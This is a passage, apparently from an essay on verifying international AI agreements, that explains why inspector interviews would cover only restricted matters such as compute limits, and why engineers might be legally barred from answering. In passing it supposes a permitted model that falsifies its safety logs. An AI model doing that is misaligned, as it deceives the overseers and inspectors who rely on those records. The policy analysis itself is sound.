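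Interviews would also cover only what the agreement restricted. Inspectors checking a limit on computing power would have no reason to ask whether a permitted model falsified its safety logs, and the engineer might not be allowed to tell them. The country would have to authorise its staff to answer specific questions. Without that authorisation, an American engineer who described a classified training run to a foreign inspector could face prosecution under the Espionage Act.
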